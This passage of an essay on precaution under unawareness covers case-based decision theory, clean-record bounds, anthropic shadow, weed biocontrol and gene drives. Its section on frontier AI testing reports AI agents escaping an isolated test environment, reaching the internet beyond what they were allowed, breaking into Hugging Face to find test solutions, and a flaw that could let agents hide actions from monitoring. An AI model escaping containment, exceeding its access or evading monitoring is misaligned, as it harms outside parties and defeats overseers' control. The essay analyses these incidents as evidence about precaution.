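DiGiovanni replies that something could be lost by ignoring unawareness, because people have other values. Someone who breaks a promise for the sake of the far future, with no reason to think the far future will benefit, has broken it for nothing. He also finds the advice to ignore unawareness unclear, since it could mean concentrating on near-term effects or weighing every speculative long-run effect and going with a best guess.

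The wager also wrongly treats unranked options as if they were equal. Suppose the policymaker thinks there is a 10% chance that her doubts are misplaced, in which case deploying is better than waiting by 20. If her doubts are sound, deploying is worse by 5 under the second set of probabilities and better by 15 under the first. Its overall advantage is then 0.1 × 20 − 0.9 × 5 = −2.5 under the second set and 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 15 = 15.5 under the first. The options are still unranked because the advantage is negative under one set and positive under the other. Deploying would rank higher only if the chance that her doubts are misplaced exceeded 20%, and a larger original disagreement would raise that threshold.

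A commenter called Arepo gave a different reason for ignoring the unknown. He assigns "genuine unknowns" an expected value of zero and revises it when he learns something. He argues that expected value works well for short-term decisions and that the long term is no different in principle. DiGiovanni objects, like Thorstad and Mogensen, that nobody has reason to think the unknown benefits and harms balance exactly, and adds that discovering even one new consideration would upset the balance. That objection is fair if zero is meant as a belief. Zero is easier to defend as a working assumption, but anyone who adopts it has adopted the naive rule, and so must reject both the usual reason for precaution and the sceptic's argument.

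### Thinking for longer

West (2026), in *Unawareness as a computational constraint*, argues that much unawareness is unfinished reasoning. In the beef example, a campaigner may already know that people switch to smaller animals and that those animals spend more days on farms per calorie, but not yet have combined these facts. If so, she can reduce her unawareness by thinking, and perhaps estimate how much is left.

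Let *v* be her current estimate of how much better one option is than the other. As in Steele and Stefánsson's Awareness Reflection, West assumes that it already equals the estimate she expects to have after further thought. Let *R* be the total squared movement that she still expects. Cantelli's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, then limits the chance that unlimited thought would reverse her ranking:

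*P*(reversal) ≤ 1 / (1 + *v*²/*R*)

Suppose *v* is 10 and her last three considerations moved it by 20, 10 and 5. If she expects the movements to keep halving, *R* is 2.5² + 1.25² + …, or about 8.3, and the chance of a reversal is at most about 8%. West expects movements to shrink like this because people can roughly tell which considerations matter most by their own standards, and examine those first.

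His example is the chess program Stockfish, which decides whether to keep searching based partly on how often its preferred move has changed. In one search, the preferred move changes at the 16th and 18th rounds, and the program stops at the 20th because the move has stayed the same for three rounds.

The inequality is sound, but *R* is a guess about considerations the campaigner has not yet reached. If she allows a 10% chance that there is another consideration that would move her estimate by 50, up or down, *R* rises to about 258 and the limit on the chance of a reversal rises from 8% to 72%. West accepts that the limit need not be low. Pedro Afonso, another commenter, pointed out that chess programs have learned from huge numbers of games and can fail badly in unfamiliar positions. West agreed that estimates of *R* depend on such experience, although the inequality does not.

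West also assumes that every estimate is a single number, which DiGiovanni denies. If the campaigner's estimate is a range from −5 to 15, there is no single *v* to put into the formula. West therefore answers people who already accept precise estimates and worry that they have not thought enough, more than he answers DiGiovanni.

For those people, it gives precaution and reversibility a definite but temporary role. The conservationist should keep the moth in its cage while her estimate is still moving a lot. With *v* at 89, the chance of a reversal drops to 5% once *R* has fallen to about 417, which is roughly one further movement of 20. She could then release the moth. But West's limit covers only what she could work out from the facts she has, and she could think for years without discovering something about this species that nobody has observed.

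## What a record of good outcomes can show

The conservationist could find out what happened when other people released insects to control weeds, and so learn things she could not work out by thinking. Such a record is especially useful under unawareness because people can count disasters without having foreseen their causes. If a hundred releases went well, that is some evidence against every way a release could go wrong, including ways nobody has described.

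A count can also indicate how often surprises happen, which historical induction, as Grant and Quiggin define it, cannot do. But a record supports a rule only if the past cases resemble the new one in the ways that matter and somebody observed how they ended. The record must also include the cases that failed, the results of people who followed a different rule in similar circumstances, and enough cases to reveal a rare but very large loss.

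### Which past cases count

The economists Gilboa and Schmeidler (1995) built a theory of choice on past cases instead of possible states of the world. Each case consists of a problem that somebody faced, the act she chose and the result. To judge an act *a* in a new problem *p*, the decision-maker recalls every case in which someone chose that act, multiplies the utility of each result by the similarity of the old problem to the new one, and adds up the products:

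*U*(*a*) = Σ *s*(*p*, *q*) × *u*(*r*)

Here *q* is the old problem, *r* is the result, and the similarity *s* lies between 0 and 1.

As Gilboa and Schmeidler explain in *A Theory of Case-Based Decisions*, this method suits "structural ignorance", in which the decision-maker has no ready list of possible states and cannot easily construct one. A couple hiring a nanny, for example, can't list everything that might go wrong with each candidate, but they can read references from earlier employers and give more weight to those from families like their own. When President Clinton was deciding whether to intervene in Bosnia, supporters pointed to the Gulf War and opponents to Vietnam.

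Suppose the conservationist knows of three releases and two programmes of uprooting by hand. The figures are invented, and zero marks a result she would find barely acceptable.

| Past case | Similarity | Utility | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beetle released against a shrub | 0.8 | 5 | 4 |
| Fly released against a thistle | 0.5 | 4 | 2 |
| Toad released against a beetle | 0.2 | −30 | −6 |
| Shrub uprooted by hand | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
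| Thistle uprooted by hand | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |

Releasing the moth scores 0 and uprooting the cactus scores 1.5, so she keeps the moth in its cage. If she rated the toad's similarity to the moth at 0.1 instead of 0.2, releasing the moth would score 3 and she would do that instead. Her decision depends on how much a moth that eats cactus resembles a toad that eats almost anything, and she has to settle that before she can use the formula.

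Gilboa and Schmeidler regard similarity as subjective, much as Savage regarded probability, and they argue that ordinary statistics depend on it too. A patient who asks how often an operation succeeds will want the figure for people of her own age and sex, not for everyone who has had it. But no past patient was exactly like her, so even a simple count of past successes requires someone to judge which cases are similar enough to include.

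Who judges therefore matters. A developer benefits from comparing his mine with the safest ones, and his opponents benefit from comparing it with the worst. Their judgements would be easier to trust if someone with no stake in the decision had chosen the criteria before anyone looked up the results.

People can also learn which similarities matter. Gilboa and Schmeidler describe a car buyer who has driven a red car and a white car from each of two makes. If both cars of one make were good and both of the other were bad, she can conclude that make matters more than colour, and use this when she compares other cars. Their basic formula cannot represent this learning, because it holds similarity fixed as the number of cases grows.

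But Mary could learn this only because some of the cars were bad. If all four had been good, she would have no evidence about whether make or colour mattered. Similarly, a record of only harmless releases doesn't help the conservationist work out which features make a release dangerous, so she has little basis for judging whether her moth resembles the earlier insects in the ways that matter.

The formula can also favour an option because it has been chosen more often. Suppose someone has chosen one option ten times, with results worth 1 each, and another twice, with results worth 4 each. If all the cases are equally similar to the present one, the first option scores 10 and the second scores 8. Gilboa and Schmeidler show that the ranking reverses if she raises her standards and measures each result against 2, counting anything lower as a disappointment. The scores are then −10 and 4. Using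 averages instead would also favour the second option, by 4 to 1. But an average can hide how little evidence there is, because a single, barely similar case can produce the same average as a hundred close ones.

Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that someone who learns from past cases will eventually choose the option with the best average result almost every time, if she faces exactly the same problem repeatedly and adjusts her standards in a suitable way. In the proof, she tries every option infinitely often. She could do that with restaurants, but a society cannot keep trying an option whose failure is permanent.

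### Missing failures and missing comparisons

A record of good outcomes can mislead because of how people collected it. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, imagines a researcher who finds ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet, none of whom has had a fatal heart attack. This gives him little or no evidence that the diet is good for the heart, because he would probably have found ten such people even if it were quite unhealthy. If he had picked ten young people on the diet at random and all had lived to 100, their survival would be good evidence that it is healthy.

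The ten life histories could be identical in both versions. Anyone who wants to learn from successful companies or technologies faces the same difficulty, since a list drawn up today leaves out the failures that have disappeared. A better method is to list everyone who tried and follow them all to the end. Forgotten failures can also distort a person's own judgement. In Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory, a case that she does not recall has a similarity of zero, so it has no effect on her decision.

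Even a complete record of one rule's outcomes doesn't show that it is better than another. Suppose releasing insects goes badly at 2% of remote sites and 20% of sites near farms, while uprooting by hand goes badly at 1% and 10%. If regulators released insects at 90 remote sites and 10 near farms, they would expect about 4 failures. If they uprooted by hand at 10 remote sites and 90 near farms, they would expect about 9. Releasing insects would appear safer, although it is twice as likely to go badly at either kind of site.

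Sometimes people can work out what would have happened under the other rule. Gilboa and Schmeidler give the example of Jane, who takes one road to the airport, arrives on time and learns that the other road was closed. She can add to her memory a hypothetical case in which she took the other road and arrived late. A study that finds poison under a proposed mine also supplies a hypothetical case, but rejecting the mine without a study does not.

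### How many clean cases are enough

Even a complete and relevant record may be too short to reveal a rare disaster. Suppose that each case has the same chance *p* of ending in disaster and that the cases are independent. The chance of *n* cases in a row without a disaster is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians often take as an upper bound the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

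*p* ≈ 3/*n*

A record of 100 clean cases is compatible with a disaster rate of up to about 3%. If the rate were higher, the chance of seeing no disasters in 100 cases would have been less than about 5%. This does not mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 3%, because that probability also depends on other evidence about the rate.

Whether 3% is low enough depends on how bad a disaster would be. If a disaster does 10,000 times as much harm as an ordinary case does good, the activity is worthwhile only if disasters happen in fewer than about one case in 10,000. To bring the upper bound down to that level, people would need about 30,000 cases without a disaster.

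| Clean cases | Disaster rate they allow | Loss at which the activity breaks even at that rate, as a multiple of the ordinary gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 3 |
| 100 | 3% | 33 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 330 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10,000 |

As a rough guide, *n* clean cases can justify an activity on their own only if the loss from a disaster would be less than *n*/3 times the ordinary gain. A less demanding standard doesn't change this much. Someone who starts by thinking every disaster rate from 0 to 1 equally likely will have an average estimate of 1/(*n* + 2) after *n* clean cases, so she would still need about 10,000 clean cases to accept a loss of 10,000 times the ordinary gain. With severe unawareness, she can't put a limit on the loss, so she can't say how many cases would be enough.

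The number of cases that count can also be much smaller than the number recorded. If 60 of the 100 releases happened in the past thirty years, and an insect usually takes thirty years to become a pest, only the other 40 have had time to go wrong. The upper bound is then about 7%. If observers also notice only half of all disasters, the bound roughly doubles again. A hundred mines dug into the same layer of rock may count as little more than one case, because they would probably all share any hidden hazard.

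A short record can make a bad gamble look excellent. Consider a bet that wins 1 with a probability of 0.99 and loses 200 otherwise. On average it loses 1.01 per round:

0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 200 = −1.01

Yet the chance of 50 wins in a row is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. If a thousand people each played 50 rounds, about 605 would win every time, and they might sincerely recommend the bet to others. Someone who refused to play would appear to have given up 50 for nothing. The bound helps prevent this mistake, because the bet is worth taking only if it loses less than about 0.5% of the time, and after 50 wins the loss rate could still be nearly 6%. Bringing the bound below 0.5% would take about 600 straight wins, and the chance of that with this bet is about one in 400.

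Short records can also make caution look better than it is. A bet that loses 1 with probability 0.99 and otherwise wins 200 gains 1.01 on average, but about 60% of people who play it 50 times will lose every time. Many research projects resemble this bet. A person therefore needs some idea of whether the rare outcomes are good or bad to tell which way a short record is likely to mislead her.

### When a disaster would have left nobody to count it

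Some philosophers think a clean record is even less informative when a disaster would have killed everyone who could have recorded it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that people who rely on historical frequencies will systematically underestimate risks such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes, because nobody is left to observe the histories in which such disasters killed everyone.

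Their main example can be illustrated with a thousand planets. In each period, every planet has a 50% chance of a huge eruption, and life has a 10% chance of surviving one. After one period, 500 planets have had no eruption and 500 have had one, but only 50 of the planets with an eruption still have life. Of the 550 living planets, just 50, or one in eleven, have an eruption in their past. Inhabitants who took this as the true rate would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. This factor grows without limit as the chance of surviving an eruption approaches zero.

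Max Tegmark and Bostrom had similarly argued in 2005 that if intelligent observers take 4.6 billion years to evolve, they will always find that their planet has lasted that long. So the Earth's survival couldn't rule out even the hypothesis that disasters typically sterilise places like ours every thousand years.

Thomas replies that this argument leaves out part of the evidence. Planets with frequent eruptions tend to lose their inhabitants, so anyone still being alive is a reason to think that eruptions are rare. Suppose someone knows that an eruption kills everyone 90% of the time, but doesn't know whether the chance of an eruption in each period is 1/2 or 1/11. She finds that life on her planet has lasted for eleven periods, with one eruption. The table shows how probable each part of this evidence would be.

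| Evidence | If the chance is 1/2 | If the chance is 1/11 | What it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life survives eleven periods | 0.14% | 39% | 1/11, by about 280 to 1 |
| One eruption, given survival | 39% | 10% | 1/2, by about 4 to 1 |
| Both together | 0.05% | 3.9% | 1/11, by about 72 to 1 |

The second row shows the effect that worries Ćirković and his co-authors. Among survivors, a record of one eruption in eleven periods is evidence for a higher rate than the one observed. But survival itself is much stronger evidence against a higher rate, and the combined evidence favours the observed rate. Thomas calls ignoring the evidence from survival a form of base-rate neglect, the mistake a doctor makes when she considers a test result but forgets how common the disease is. He shows that a long enough record should make a person confident that the true rate is close to the observed one.

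He also asks us to imagine Jill, who lives on Mars and watches the Earth. She would have survived an eruption that killed everyone on Earth, so no shadow affects her, and she can estimate the rate from the record in the usual way. Jack, on Earth, knows everything relevant that she knows. The only difference is that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill, and Thomas sees no reason why either of them should learn anything about volcanoes from that.

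Thomas assumes that people should match their confidence to the known chances in ordinary circumstances, even when the outcome will affect how many people ever exist. He acknowledges that this is controversial. A person could instead match her confidence to the chances in an imagined position where she doesn't yet know who she is. Finding out who she is would then make small populations more probable. If one possible world contains 10 people and another 100, learning that she is one particular person favours the smaller world by ten to one. On this view, Jill's estimate could differ from the one she would make for an ordinary coin. Thomas thinks our everyday reasoning about chances should not depend on such a strange starting point.

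Thomas's argument seems right on the main point, since Jack's evidence doesn't become weaker just because he couldn't have had different evidence. The forum post *Against Anthropic Shadow* also concludes that the simple estimate is probably sound, though it notes that many able people disagree. The case of the centenarians is different because the researcher went looking for survivors, whereas nobody chose the Earth from a larger group of planets because it had survived.

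Survival can therefore provide evidence about hazards that nobody has listed. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall used the roughly 200,000 years that *Homo sapiens* has survived to estimate its rate of extinction from natural causes. As Thomas explains, this survival supports a rate of one in 100 million per year about a million times more strongly than a rate of seven in 100,000. The 3/*n* rule gives an upper bound of about one in 67,000 per year. These figures cover every natural hazard present throughout that time, including any that scientists have yet to discover, but not hazards that people have only recently begun to create.

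Even without an anthropic shadow, a record of *n* years without a disaster only limits the annual risk to about 3/*n*. If an eruption were certain to kill everyone, Thomas would compare a history with no eruptions to a coin that has landed tails 1,000 times in a row. The chance of heads is probably close to zero, but it could still be as high as 0.3%. That might be negligible in a coin game, but it would be an alarmingly high annual chance of extinction.

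### Records of ignored warnings and false alarms

The best-known historical evidence for precaution is the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*. The first volume (2001) contains fourteen case studies, including ones on asbestos, overfishing and mad cow disease, and the second (2013) adds about twenty more. In most of them, somebody warned of a danger, the authorities did little for years, and serious harm followed. For example, a British factory inspector reported that asbestos dust was harmful in 1898, a century before Britain banned the material.

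These histories show that waiting for proof can do great harm, but they can't show how often it does, because the agency mostly chose cases in which the warning proved right. Officials who ignored a few dozen correct warnings had terrible judgement if they received only fifty serious warnings over the period, but their judgement may have been fairly good if they received five thousand and nearly all the rest were baseless. To tell the difference, we would need a list of warnings drawn up without regard to what happened next.

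Most of the cases also involve hazards that someone had already named, so they support acting on unproven warnings, which is precaution under ambiguity. Chlorofluorocarbons are closer to a case of unawareness, since companies had been making them for more than forty years before chemists warned in 1974 that they could damage the ozone layer. A rule that applies only after an early warning would not have stopped anyone from starting to use them.

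Critics complain that precaution leads to many false alarms, and a collection of ignored warnings cannot show whether it does. *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, by Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner in the second volume, reviewed 88 alleged false alarms gathered from published claims and interviews with experts. Hansen and Tickner concluded that in only four cases had a government regulated a risk that turned out not to be real: the 1976 swine flu campaign in the United States, saccharin, food irradiation and a maize disease called southern corn leaf blight.

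This is a useful correction to the critics, because most of their examples did not show what they claimed. But it doesn't follow that the other 84 cases were justified precautions, because they included risks that scientists were still arguing about, alarms that had never led to regulation, and precautions that replaced one risk with another. The last group matters a great deal to Sunstein's objection, since a precaution that creates a new danger can be a mistake even if the original danger was real. Four out of 88 is also not the rate at which precaution fails, which researchers could find only by starting with all precautionary regulations, including those that nobody complained about.

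Successful precautions are particularly hard to count. If a government restricts a dangerous chemical before many people have been exposed, there may never be enough cases of illness to prove that it was dangerous. The restriction might then be disputed indefinitely, or critics might list it as a false alarm. Restrictions on harmless chemicals can also survive, because nobody collects the evidence that would show the chemicals are safe. The missing evidence could therefore favour either side, so we can't correct for it by assuming that precaution prevented much harm.

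### A record of pest control

Researchers have better counts for the conservationist's own problem. In *What Magnitude Are Observed Non-Target Impacts from Weed Biocontrol?* (2014), David Suckling and René Sforza reviewed 512 insects and other organisms that people had deliberately released to control weeds. More than 99% had no known significant harmful effect on other plants. This record is much more informative than a collection of famous failures because it starts with the releases and so includes the uneventful ones.

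If more than 99% of the agents were harmless, at most five were harmful, so the 95% upper bound on the rate of serious harm is about 2%. Using the earlier figures for the moth, the conservationist should release it unless its chance of becoming a pest is above about 8%. At 2%, releasing it would be worth about 67 units, compared with 0 for uprooting by hand. Even if observers had missed half of the serious cases, the bound would be only about 4%. So if her moth is similar to these agents, and a pest would do no more than 1,000 units of damage, the record supports releasing it.

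If the damage could reach 10,000, the chance of the moth causing it would have to stay below about 0.9%, and the record could no longer settle the question. Scientists had also tested most of the 512 agents on other plants before release. Their success therefore supports testing first, as Grant and Quiggin's Modified Form would require, much more than it supports releasing an insect that nobody has studied. The count leaves out the toads that Australians released against beetles in 1935, because it covers only agents released against weeds. Including predators of every kind would make the record less reassuring.

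One of the two agents that did the most harm was the prickly pear moth itself. Steele and Stefánsson describe its release in 1920s Australia as having a happy ending, but Australia has no native cacti. In 1957, people released the same species on the Caribbean island of Nevis. It spread to other islands, reached Florida by 1989 and began to eat native prickly pears. Anyone who had relied on the Australian success would have seen a moth that destroyed its target and left other plants alone. They could easily have missed the most important fact, that the moth had no native cacti to attack there.

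A record also depends on which harms people decide to count. Suckling and Sforza looked for direct effects on plants. Dean Pearson and Ragan Callaway reported an indirect effect in *Biological control agents elevate hantavirus by subsidizing deer mouse populations* (2006). In North America, flies released to control a weed, knapweed, had become winter food for deer mice, which can carry a virus dangerous to people. Researchers who reviewed only damage to plants would count those flies as harmless, however careful they were. People who count outcomes don't have to list the causes of harm, but they still have to notice the harm and recognise it as part of the result.

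The pest-control record can therefore support the claim that releasing a tested insect against a weed seldom does serious direct harm to other plants. Neither that record nor the histories of ignored warnings can show that precaution is a good rule in general. To test that broader claim, researchers would have to choose decisions before looking at their outcomes, include both cautious and incautious ones made in similar conditions, and follow them long enough to see slow effects. They would also have to count the benefits people gave up by being cautious, which are as easy to overlook as the disasters that caution prevented.

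## Where the justification fails for high-stakes technologies

Testing an insect on native plants before releasing it usually does no harm and leaves a regulator free to refuse the insect if the results are bad. Grant and Quiggin assume both in their game between a developer and a regulator, in which precaution becomes a rule about who must produce the evidence. The game is a good argument for precaution in ordinary projects, but its assumptions are much harder to meet when a technology can spread by itself or fail permanently.

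### The developer and the regulator

As before, the developer keeps the benefit of the mine and the public bears any damage. The developer first decides whether to pay for a study. The regulator, who cares about everyone's gains and losses, sees the result of any study and then approves or rejects the project. Grant and Quiggin work out what happens when neither, one or both players suspect an unlisted hazard.

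| Who suspects a hazard | What the developer does | What the regulator does |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Skips the study | Approves |
| Only the developer | Skips the study, since it could only give her a reason to refuse | Approves |
| Only the regulator | Studies if he foresees that she will refuse an unstudied mine, and otherwise skips it | Approves only if a study finds no poison |
| Both | Studies under the Modified Form, which allows risks with a fallback, but not under the Strong Form | Approves only if a study finds no poison |

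A developer's own suspicions do not protect the public. On the earlier figures, he has no reason to pay for a study unless the regulator refuses unstudied mines. If she refuses them, under the Modified Form he pays for a study when the benefit minus its cost is greater than the cost, so he would pay up to 5.

This result requires a study that always finds the poison, does no damage itself and reaches the regulator unaltered. The developer has to predict her refusal, because a developer who expects approval will skip the study and then be refused. Refusal has to leave the public no worse off than before. The game also has only one developer, so nobody else opens the mine after she turns him down.

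### Studies that miss and studies that do harm

Grant and Quiggin do not relax these assumptions. The calculations below, which are not theirs, extend the mine example to show how much depends on the assumptions.

Let *q* be the chance that the study finds the poison if it is there. One site in five contains poison, and approving such a site is worth 10 − 0.5 × 200 = −90 on average. Studying first is therefore worth

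4.6 − 0.2 × 90 × (1 − *q*) = 4.6 − 18(1 − *q*)

This gives the break-even detection rate of about 74% mentioned earlier, but the requirement becomes much stricter as the possible damage grows.

| Damage from a leak | Average value of approving a poisoned site | Detection rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | −90 | 74% |
| 2,000 | −990 | 98% |
| 20,000 | −9,990 | 99.8% |

It is also hard to find out whether a study is this good. At a damage of 2,000, the regulator can tolerate a miss rate of about 2.3%. By the 3/*n* rule for clean records, she would have to see the study detect the poison at about 130 poisoned sites in a row to be reasonably confident that its miss rate is no higher. She could arrange such a trial for known poisons, but not for a hazard that nobody has thought of.

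The developer, meanwhile, would prefer a study that misses problems. His expected gain is 9 − 2*q*, which is 7 for a perfect study and 9 for one that never finds anything. A burden of proof gives him a reason to produce a study but not to make it a good one, so someone else has to set the standard and check the work.

A study can also cause the harm it is meant to detect. Suppose that drilling the test holes releases any poison present with probability *t*. Even if the study never misses poison, it is worth 4.6 − 40*t*, which is negative once *t* passes 11.5%. With damage of 2,000, the limit is about 1.2%. The developer also loses his fallback, because he could now lose more by studying than the price of the study.

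### Gene drives

A gene drive is a genetic change that its carriers pass on to nearly all their offspring instead of the usual half. Researchers hope to use gene drives to reduce the number of mosquitoes that carry malaria or to make them unable to transmit the parasite.

Suppose that one copy of a gene in 1,000 carries a drive, that the drive does not affect the mosquitoes' survival or reproduction, and that it always converts a mosquito's other copy of the gene. Under random mating, the share of copies without the drive is squared each generation. The drive's share therefore rises slowly at first, from 0.1% to 0.2% and then 0.4%, but reaches about 64% after ten generations and 98% after twelve. An ordinary gene with no effect on survival or reproduction would stay near 0.1%. Real drives are less efficient and mosquitoes can evolve resistance, but the calculation shows why a small release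 may spread through most of a population.

*Gene Drives on the Horizon* (2016), a report from the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, found too little evidence to support releasing gene drives into the environment, but it supported laboratory research and highly controlled field trials. It recommended testing in phases, from preparation and laboratory work to field research, staged release and later surveillance. The World Health Organization's guidance on genetically modified mosquitoes, revised in 2021, follows a similar sequence. Both resemble the Modified Form, since researchers who find trouble at one stage can stop before the next.

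Staged testing works well in the laboratory. Researchers can keep tropical mosquitoes in sealed rooms in a city too cold for them, so any that escaped would probably die without breeding. In a 2018 experiment led from Imperial College London, a gene drive wiped out caged populations of a malaria mosquito within 11 generations. But no cage contains the bats, fish and rival mosquitoes that the insect lives among. To learn how an ecosystem would respond, researchers eventually have to work outdoors, and an outdoor trial of a drive that spreads without limit may become a full release. The safest tests are therefore the least likely to reveal unexpected ecological effects.

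Recalling a gene drive is also difficult. Biologists have proposed releasing a second drive to overwrite the first. Even if this worked, it would leave engineered DNA in the wild and would not bring back anything that had died out in the meantime. Some newer drives are designed to fade after a number of generations, which makes a real fallback possible. But success with one of these is only limited evidence about a drive that does not fade, which has the added hazard of persisting.

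Regulators can learn something from the closest past cases, but they can't use them to estimate how often an unlimited gene drive would go wrong. Sterile insects, which public agencies have released for decades, leave no descendants. *Wolbachia*, a bacterium released in mosquitoes since 2011 to fight dengue, does spread through wild populations, but nobody uses it to eliminate a species. Insects released to control weeds also reproduce and spread, but scientists chose them for what they eat and did not engineer how they pass on their genes.

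The status quo is fairly secure in Grant and Quiggin's sense because its outcome is familiar. If nobody releases a gene drive, people will go on fighting malaria with nets, drugs, vaccines and insecticides, and they can expect about 600,000 deaths a year, mostly of young children in Africa. This outcome may become less predictable as mosquitoes become resistant to insecticides.

### Tests of frontier AI

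The companies that train the most capable AI models also test them before release, and in July 2026 one of these tests harmed outsiders. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. It had deliberately turned off safeguards that would have limited what the models did, and it ran the test in what it described as a highly isolated environment (OpenAI, 2026). The models still reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for solutions to the test.

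The damage seems to have been limited. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models obtained some private data from Hugging Face, and the incident did not affect OpenAI's customers' data. But a fallback option requires a guarantee beforehand that the damage will be limited, and OpenAI had not been able to give one.

A fallback also depends on somebody noticing the problem in time. An OpenAI team saw an agent, a model working through a task by itself, gain forbidden internet access in late May, but this information did not reach the people who could have stopped the test. The leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand how serious this was, and the tests resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

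A defender of testing could answer that the test revealed a danger before OpenAI had released the research model mainly responsible, and that the company can build a better laboratory. OpenAI has tried to do so during two pauses. In August, it said it had stopped reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller-scale training and testing continued. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company had held back another large run for longer and restarted it on August 28.

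In September, OpenAI paused training again after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before resuming training on October 1. The pause lasted 11 days, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*.

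These pauses are good examples of reversible decisions, because OpenAI stopped, learned something and started again, losing days or weeks. But each pause followed an escape, so the company was responding to a danger it had already seen. The September escape also came after the August repairs, which suggests that the first round of checks missed something. Later, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, described flaws they had found in a pilot review earlier in 2026. One flaw could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times notes that they had not verified the fixes.

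A developer can fully withdraw a model only if no one else has a copy. OpenAI was able to deactivate and encrypt the internal research model involved in the breach, and did so, because it had never released the model. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, loses that option because anyone may have copied them. According to Particle.news' *OpenAI Indefinitely Delays Open-Weight Model Launch*, OpenAI gave this as a reason for delaying an open-weight model. Keeping the weights private preserves the option to withdraw a model, but withdrawal does not undo what people have already done with it.

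The record of past tests is also less useful than its length suggests, because even a hundred uneventful tests of weaker models reveal little about a model that can find a way out where they could not. There is now a record of failures as well, since OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. These failures are strong evidence that there will be more escapes, and a good reason to spend money on containment. They do not show how likely a permanent disaster is, because none of them was one.

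### When other developers continue

Precaution requires a secure option, and a single AI developer may not have one. If the developer stops, the result depends on what its rivals do. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had promised to pause training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. It withdrew that commitment in February 2026, citing what would happen if just one developer paused to put safety measures in place, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

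Whether this argument is sound depends on how the developers' risks combine. Suppose a careful company's next system has a 2% chance of causing a disaster and a careless rival's has a 5% chance. If only the first system to arrive matters, and each company is equally likely to build it, a pause by the careful company alone raises the risk from 3.5% to 5%. But if both systems would otherwise be built and either could cause the disaster, the same pause lowers the risk from about 6.9% to 5%.

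A careful company cannot use precaution to decide whether to stay in the race or pause, because it does not know which option is more cautious. It also has a financial interest in believing that it makes the race safer, so outsiders have reason to check its estimates. OpenAI's pauses show that one developer can stop for a few weeks while others continue, but they are weak evidence about a pause of several years, during which a company could lose its position.

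A regulator with authority over every developer would be in a better position, much closer to the one in Grant and Quiggin's game. If she refused permission to one company, no rival could take its place. No government has that authority worldwide, so she would need agreements with other countries and a way to check that those countries were keeping them.

### Lack of evidence and lack of a safe choice

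Gene drives and AI raise different kinds of difficulty for precautionary rules. Sometimes a decision-maker can follow such a rule but has no good evidence that it will serve her well, and sometimes she has no safe option to choose.

A regulator cannot infer from past surprises how large the next one will be, so she may be right to refuse a project even if she cannot show this from her record. The lack of evidence therefore does not count against precaution. The regulator of the first unlimited gene drive is in this position. She knows roughly what will follow if she refuses it, but she has no record from which to judge whether refusal is better.

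The lone AI developer has a more basic problem. It cannot fall back on the status quo because stopping may not be safe, and a longer record of successful precautions in other fields would not change that. The Modified Form has a similar problem when the test it would recommend as a cautious step can escape the laboratory. To make the rule usable again, people would have to change the situation, either by building laboratories that can contain such tests or by binding rivals to the same pause.

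When the rule can be applied but has no record to support it, other reasons might justify it. Economists offer one that depends on learning, and Nassim Taleb and his co-authors offer one that depends on the size of the loss.

### Adopting a technology slowly

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) ask how quickly an economy should adopt a new technology that improves faster than the old one but may prove harmful. Each sector can use either technology. If a disaster comes, some of the sectors that have switched will be unable to switch back. They suggest, for example, that schools might be unable to get rid of language models even after discovering that the models harm learning.

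A planner starts with a probability that a disaster is coming and lowers it as time passes without one. If the possible damage is large, she should let a sector switch once

α*Q*ₙ − *Q*ₒ > μλη × [*Q*ₒ/(ρ − *g*ₒ) + (δ − α)*Q*ₙ/(ρ − *g*ₙ)]

*Q*ₒ and *Q*ₙ measure the quality of the old and new technologies, *g*ₒ and *g*ₙ their growth rates, and α how well the new one suits the sector. The left side is the yearly gain from switching. On the right, μ is the current probability that a disaster is coming, λ the rate at which it would arrive, and η the chance that the sector would be stuck with the new technology. The brackets contain the loss if it is stuck, which is the old output it gives up plus the damage, δ, beyond what the new technology produces. The discount rate, ρ, converts future losses to a present value.

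In one illustration, the planner starts with a 20% probability of disaster, which would take 20 years on average to arrive. Half of the sectors using the new technology would then be stuck with it, and the damage would be between one and five times a sector's output. If the old technology grows by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, full adoption should take about 40 years. If the new one grows by 3.8%, full adoption should take almost 60 years.

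The condition gives similar results for a single sector. With these figures, a sector facing damage of three times its output should wait about 35 years at the slower growth rate and about 48 at the faster one. By year 35, the planner's probability of disaster has fallen to about 4%.

In the model, a more capable technology arrives later because it also does more damage, and because a short delay matters less when most of the benefits are far in the future. The result reverses if the damage would be smaller than the technology's own output.

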